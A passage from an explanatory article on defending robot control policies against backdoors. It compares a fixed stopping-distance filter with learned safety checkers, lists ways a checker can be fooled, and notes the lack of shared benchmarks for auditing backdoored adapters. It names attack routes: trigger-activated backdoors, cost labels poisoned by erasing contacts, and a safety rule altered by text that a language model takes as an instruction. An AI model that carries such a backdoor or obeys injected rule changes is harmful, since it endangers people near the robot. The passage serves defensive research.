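In this formula, v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.35 metres to stop. If a range sensor shows that the nearest obstacle is closer than this distance plus a margin, the filter orders the robot to slow down. It does so whether the policy was trained on correct cost labels, was trained on labels with contacts erased or is responding to a trigger. The filter uses neither the cost critic nor λ, so poisoned cost labels don't affect it.

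The filter's protection depends on its rule and sensors. It could prevent the collision at the crossing in the test of Daze, or many of the extra hazard contacts in *PNAct* if it had the hazards' locations. It would not stop an arm that carefully puts the wrong object on a plate, as in GoBA. A filter that measures distance to walls and people won't protect a glass that its sensor can't detect.

The filter's own inputs can be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe four ways in which a safety checker based on a world model can fail:

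- Its picture of the present is false, for example because a sticker near a glass door hides the door from the checker.
- Its predictions of movement are false, for instance because it assumes too much friction.
- Someone has changed the safety rule it applies, perhaps through text that a language model reads as an instruction.
- It is too confident in a situation unlike its training.

A fixed stopping rule avoids some of these problems because it has no language input and makes no long predictions. It still depends on the range sensor and on a realistic estimate of the braking rate. If the floor is wet and the true braking rate is 1 m/s², the robot in the example needs 0.6 metres to stop, not 0.35. Developers can assume a lower rate to be cautious, but the robot then slows down more often in narrow spaces.

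A learned checker can assess situations that no written rule covers, so some robots may need one as well as a fixed filter. The filter's decision should then be final, and it should have its own sensors where possible so that it doesn't share the policy's errors.

### No common test for robot adapters

Developers have little basis for choosing between these tools, because the studies use different models, triggers and definitions of success. Liu and colleagues looked for reusable security benchmarks at each stage of a robot's life and found none for the training stage, which includes malicious adapters. They list two missing resources, test suites for auditing adapters and shared collections of backdoored models. Existing work on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning uses test setups built for individual papers.

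PADBench shows what such a collection could look like for language models. For VLAs, *AttackVLA* provides shared procedures for poisoning data and measuring attacks, but the survey doesn't classify it as a test of adapter audits. Three months after the survey, *TMT* still had to choose its own attacks and adapt other detectors one by one.

A robot benchmark would need far more clean adapters than the 50 per family in the February test. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean adapters, and a detector that needs recalibration for each base model would need that many per model. The benchmark would also need planted behaviour that raises safety cost without lowering task success, since the VLA detectors described here were tested only on attacks that made the arm fail or pursue another goal.
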